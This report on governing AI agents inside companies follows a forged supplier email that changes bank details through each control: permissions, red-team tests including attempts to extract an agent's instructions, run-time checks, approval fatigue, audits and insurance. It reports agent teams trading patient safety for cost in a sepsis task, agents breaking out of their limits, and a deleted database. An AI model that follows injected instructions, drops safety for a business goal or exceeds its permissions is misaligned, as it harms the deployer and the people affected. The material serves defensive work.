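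In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project to apply existing standards to agents inside companies (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). One of these standards is OAuth, which gives software a token for limited access to another system. The project would also link agents to specific users and track where the agents' prompts and data came from. With that information, the manufacturer could refuse any change to the register if the only source for the change was an outside email.

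The hardest problems Booth and colleagues raise with their readers are how to grant an agent the minimum permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and how to tie its actions firmly to the person who authorised them. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In an article based on public comments, NIST then warned against reverting to outdated security practices in the rush to build agents. The series continued in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

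Deployers don't yet have a finished guide to agent identity and authorization. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is still collecting comments, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The initial project excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not help a manufacturer decide whether to trust an agent that claims to represent a supplier.

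### Testing and staged rollout

A company also needs to test whether its permissions work. IMDA describes how Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. The testers used seven employee accounts with access to different parts of the business. They began with ordinary questions and moved towards forbidden subjects, such as a property employee asking about a hotel's revenue. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its own instructions to see whether it would supply the rest.

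The manufacturer could test how its agent handles forged emails by sending them to a copy with the bank connection switched off. If the agent falls for 2 per cent of them, 100 independent tests have an 87 per cent chance of revealing the weakness, while 20 tests have only a 33 per cent chance. Even a large test covers only the kinds of forgery the testers thought of.

A staged rollout limits the damage from faults that testing missed. IMDA reports that GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding assistants in stages. It released Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025, and Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the assistants, and only on lower-risk systems. They could not connect the assistants to other tools through MCP.

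GovTech used the first phase to prepare for the second by setting up central logging and monitoring, trying out a way of connecting to approved MCP servers, and having testers attack the safeguards. The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published the case, extends the assistants to developers in other agencies, and then to vendors and contractors. GovTech is also adding outside tools gradually, starting with Figma, a design program.

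A trial without incidents is better evidence about ordinary faults than about fraud. If the manufacturer receives one well-made forgery a year on average, a three-month trial has only about a 22 per cent chance of including one. The manufacturer should therefore withhold the editing tool during the trial, as GovTech withheld MCP, instead of waiting to see whether the agent misuses it.

### Automatic checks at run time

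A run-time check examines a call just before the agent makes it and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It can be more selective than a permission. For example, it could let the agent correct a supplier's postal address but hold any change to a bank account. IMDA prefers fixed rules in software to instructions in a prompt, which an agent may forget or an attacker may bypass. IMDA accepts, though, that a model may be better at identifying harms that are hard to define, such as offensive content.

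A rule that puts every change of bank details on hold would block the change requested in the forged email, though a general search for suspicious content might miss it. Banks in the euro area must offer to compare a payee's name with the account number before a transfer, but companies can opt out for bulk payments, and the check may fail if a fraudster has opened an account in a similar name.

Some checks work better if the deployer first improves the data behind them. IMDA gives the example of Cyber Sierra, whose agent fills in security questionnaires. The company had a language model and a set of automatic measures assess each draft, and it stopped the agent after three failed attempts. But the agent also made mistakes because it was reading expired documents. Cyber Sierra fixed this by labelling its documents with versions and expiry dates, so the agent received only current ones. The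 manufacturer could mark every new bank account as unverified until a clerk has called the supplier, and have the payment software refuse to pay unverified accounts, so that neither the agent nor the software would have to judge the email.

The deployer must also decide what happens when a check fails or an approver is away. IMDA advises blocking the action by default. This is sensible for actions involving bank details, but it may delay payments to genuine suppliers.

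### Human approval

Approval requires a person to accept the agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out. Whether this stops the fraud depends largely on what the person sees. If the screen shows only "Update bank details for supplier 0417?" and a button, the clerk will probably recognise the supplier and approve the change. A better request would show the old and new accounts, the sender's full address and whether anyone has called the supplier. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear and suggests asking for a written reason before a person approves or rejects a high-risk action.

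Approval can fail even when the request is clear. Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop reading them. Automation bias often grows because a system has been right so far, and it can affect someone who sees only one request a day. Sending fewer requests reduces fatigue but may not help a clerk who has approved 499 correct changes and expects the next to be correct too. A more accurate agent can make this bias worse, because the clerk gets less practice at finding errors.

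Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval. Its coding agent has a Plan Mode, in which the user reviews and approves a whole plan before the agent starts. This works well when the important steps can be foreseen. But the agent would plan a payment run before reading the forged email, so the plan would include only paying the week's invoices. The manufacturer would still need a separate stop for changes to bank details.

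Anthropic trains its models to pause when a situation is ambiguous. Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. These pauses are useful, but a good forgery may not look ambiguous to the agent, so it may not pause.

Tencent, a Chinese technology company, tries to reduce fatigue by varying how long an approval lasts. IMDA lists the default settings of its coding agent, CodeBuddy:

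| What the agent wants to do | Approval required by default |
|---|---|
| Read files or list folders | None |
| Edit files | Yes, valid for one session |
| Run a command on the computer | Yes, valid permanently for that project or command |
| Fetch something from the internet | Yes |
| Use an outside tool through MCP | Depends on rules to allow, ask or deny, with a trust check for each new server |

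Users and organisations can loosen these settings for a prototype or tighten them for a project with access to live systems. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language. It can also ask for approval again if a command resembles one the user has approved but looks riskier, such as a routine download with a second command attached.

Lasting approvals save time when the actions they cover are similar. They would be dangerous for bank details, because a clerk's approval of a genuine change in the morning would also have covered the forged one in the afternoon. The case study gives no figures on how many requests the settings remove or how many harmful commands users still approve.

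IMDA advises deployers to check whether reviewers are paying attention by tracking how long they take to respond and how often they reject or modify the agent's proposals (the override rate). A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything, and very quick responses may indicate fatigue or automation bias. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

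The override rate is hard to interpret alone. Suppose Clerk B reviews 400 requests and rejects two. If those were the only wrong requests, Clerk B caught every error, but if 20 were wrong, Clerk B missed 18. The manufacturer could estimate how many errors Clerk B catches by planting false requests and blocking any that are approved before they take effect. If Clerk B rejects 12 of 20 planted requests, the detection rate is roughly 60 per cent. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. Planted requests are also a better basis for judging staff than a target for overrides, which clerks could meet by rejecting good requests.

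Response times are more informative when a proper check takes a minimum amount of time. Nobody can call a supplier in five seconds, so a five-second approval suggests that the clerk didn't call, unless they had called before the request appeared. A ten-minute approval is weak evidence of a call, since the clerk may have been at lunch.

### Teams of agents

A company that is short of reviewers might have agents check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents that used the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both. In each team, one agent managed the project and divided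 the work among eight coders. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

The teams tended to give up more safety than single agents to save money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A deployer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on different work.

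In the sepsis task, much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the estimated gap across all models from 24 to 4 points. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

Neither a group chat nor mutual review reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety also failed. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, but results varied by model. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the project manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. It still left an eight-point gap for Opus 4.6 in the news task.

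Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks that forced a choice between safety and a business goal, and used a language model to classify the agents' behaviour. The results are a good reason to test agents together as a team, but they don't guarantee that a safety lead will help with other models or in accounts payable.

The problem could easily arise at the manufacturer. Suppose it uses one agent to read the inbox, another to maintain the register and a third to make payments. The inbox agent passes on the new bank details from the email, the register agent enters them and the payment agent pays the account on file. Each has done its job, but none has checked whether the supplier sent the email. Tomašev and colleagues warn that harm can spread along such chains because each agent carries out any request that breaks no explicit rule. Agents may also tend not to challenge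 instructions. A safety lead in this team would be responsible for the whole process, from email to payment, and would need the power to stop a payment.

Companies can assign responsibility to people in a similar way. According to IMDA, PwC Singapore makes a "use case owner" accountable for responsible use and human oversight of a system that drafts internal reports. Other teams advise on risk, build and monitor the system, and check its drafts. Naming an owner gives the manufacturer someone to ask when it's unclear which of two departments should handle a problem, though the experiment with agents doesn't show whether doing so has the same effect on people.

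### Outside audit and certification

An outside auditor checks whether a company's controls exist and work. The manufacturer's auditor might select 30 changes to suppliers' bank details from the past year and look for evidence that a clerk called each supplier. If clerks had stopped calling, the auditor could discover this before a fraudster took advantage of it. But an annual audit would be very unlikely to stop any particular fraudulent payment.

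Certification is usually broader and less specific than task selection or audit trails. A company can be certified under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for example, by showing that it has a suitable system for managing AI. The certificate does not mean that an assessor has tested every agent, and it may provide little information about an agent whose model or tools have since changed.

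The most prominent commitments to outside audits in 2026 concern AI developers. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports.

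In December, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

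An audit of the developer's controls on its models would probably not have prevented the fraud. Such an audit covers risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. One aim is to ensure that models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways, but the accounts-payable agent used a tool that the manufacturer had given it. The developer's auditor has no reason to look at the manufacturer's register, permissions or telephone records, and the manufacturer's auditor can't see how the developer trained the model.

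The manufacturer could still benefit from a developer's audit, because it cannot check for itself whether a model tends to break out of its limits, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack. It could ask its vendor for the auditor's findings and a list of any unresolved problems. It should also ask who chose and paid the auditor, since an auditor that depends on a client for future work may hesitate to criticise it.

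### Liability and insurance

Liability rules and insurance determine who bears the loss after a failure. They can't stop the payment to the fraudster, but a company that expects to bear a loss has a reason to prevent it. In this case the manufacturer would usually still owe the real supplier €18,000, because paying a fraudster doesn't settle the debt. It could try to recover the money from its bank, the agent's vendor or its insurer.

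A claim against the vendor would depend heavily on the contract. IMDA advises deployers to settle in advance who is responsible for matters such as security, performance guarantees and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if the terms leave gaps. Even with a good contract, the vendor could argue that the manufacturer chose to let the agent edit bank details. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software but compensates only individuals, so it would not help the manufacturer recover the payment.

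Insurance against payment fraud often has a lower limit than the rest of the policy, and the insurer may require the policyholder to confirm changes of bank details by telephone. Without a record of the call, the manufacturer might be unable to claim. It should also ask whether the policy covers a change that an agent made and no employee approved.

When agents from several companies work in a chain, it is harder to decide who should pay for any harm. Tomašev and colleagues call for stricter "liability firebreaks" around irreversible tasks, to stop responsibility from passing down the chain unnoticed. The manufacturer could do this by requiring a named person or company to accept responsibility before a payment leaves the bank.

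### Substitutes and dependencies

Some controls reduce the need for others. If an agent can't edit a register, nobody has to approve its edits. GovTech reduced the burden on approvers by letting users run coding assistants in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where an agent can run some commands without asking. A fixed rule can replace a clerk when it covers everything the clerk would check, such as whether a payment is below a ceiling, but it can't replace the clerk's conversation with a supplier. Insurance can replace some prevention when the company would lose only money, but not when an error could expose other people's data.

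Other controls work only in combination. A rule that a second employee must approve a change depends on an identity system that can tell employees apart from each other and from the agent. Override rates are calculated from logs, which auditors and insurers also need. A staged rollout without monitoring only delays the risk. Run-time checks depend on task selection, because someone must first recognise that a change of bank details needs its own rule.

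Adding controls helps less if they share a weakness. Suppose a run-time check and a clerk each catch 90 per cent of forged email requests. If their mistakes are independent, one forgery in a hundred gets past both. But if both judge only the email, a forgery that deceives one will often deceive the other, and as many as one in ten could get through. Calling the number on file adds more protection than a third reading of the email because the fraudster doesn't control the answer.

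### Prevention or records

Deployers and researchers disagree about which controls deserve the most effort. Some put prevention first because an audit usually finds harm after it has happened, as it would have with the deletion of Lemkin's database. In line with this view, MSD refuses to rely on monitoring alone for its most autonomous agents.

The case for putting records first is that nobody can check or improve prevention without them. If the manufacturer goes a year without a known fraud, its controls may have worked, or no fraudster may have tried. A log of blocked attempts helps show which. Records also show where rules are missing. A preventive measure can fail quickly if the people who introduced it haven't understood the problem, as happened with OpenAI's replacement service before the Hugging Face attack.

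Official advice increasingly covers both. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October NIST and two US security agencies, CISA and the NSA, listed ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether someone can read the record before the harm becomes final. If the manufacturer waits three days before the first payment to a new account, a daily review of the register can catch the edit in time to prevent the loss, but if the agent can change the account and pay within the same minute, no human review can realistically be fast enough. How often the threat recurs also matters. A company that receives forged emails every month can learn a lot from the first one that succeeds, though the lesson helps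 little if a single failure could ruin the business.

For changes of bank details, prevention is more useful than later review, because the payment is hard to recover and a call to confirm the change with the supplier takes only a few minutes. The log is still worth keeping, since it costs very little to store, but reading it and making calls both take staff time. If a clerk has one spare hour a week, calling every supplier whose details are about to change will do more to stop this fraud than reading the log of last week's payments.
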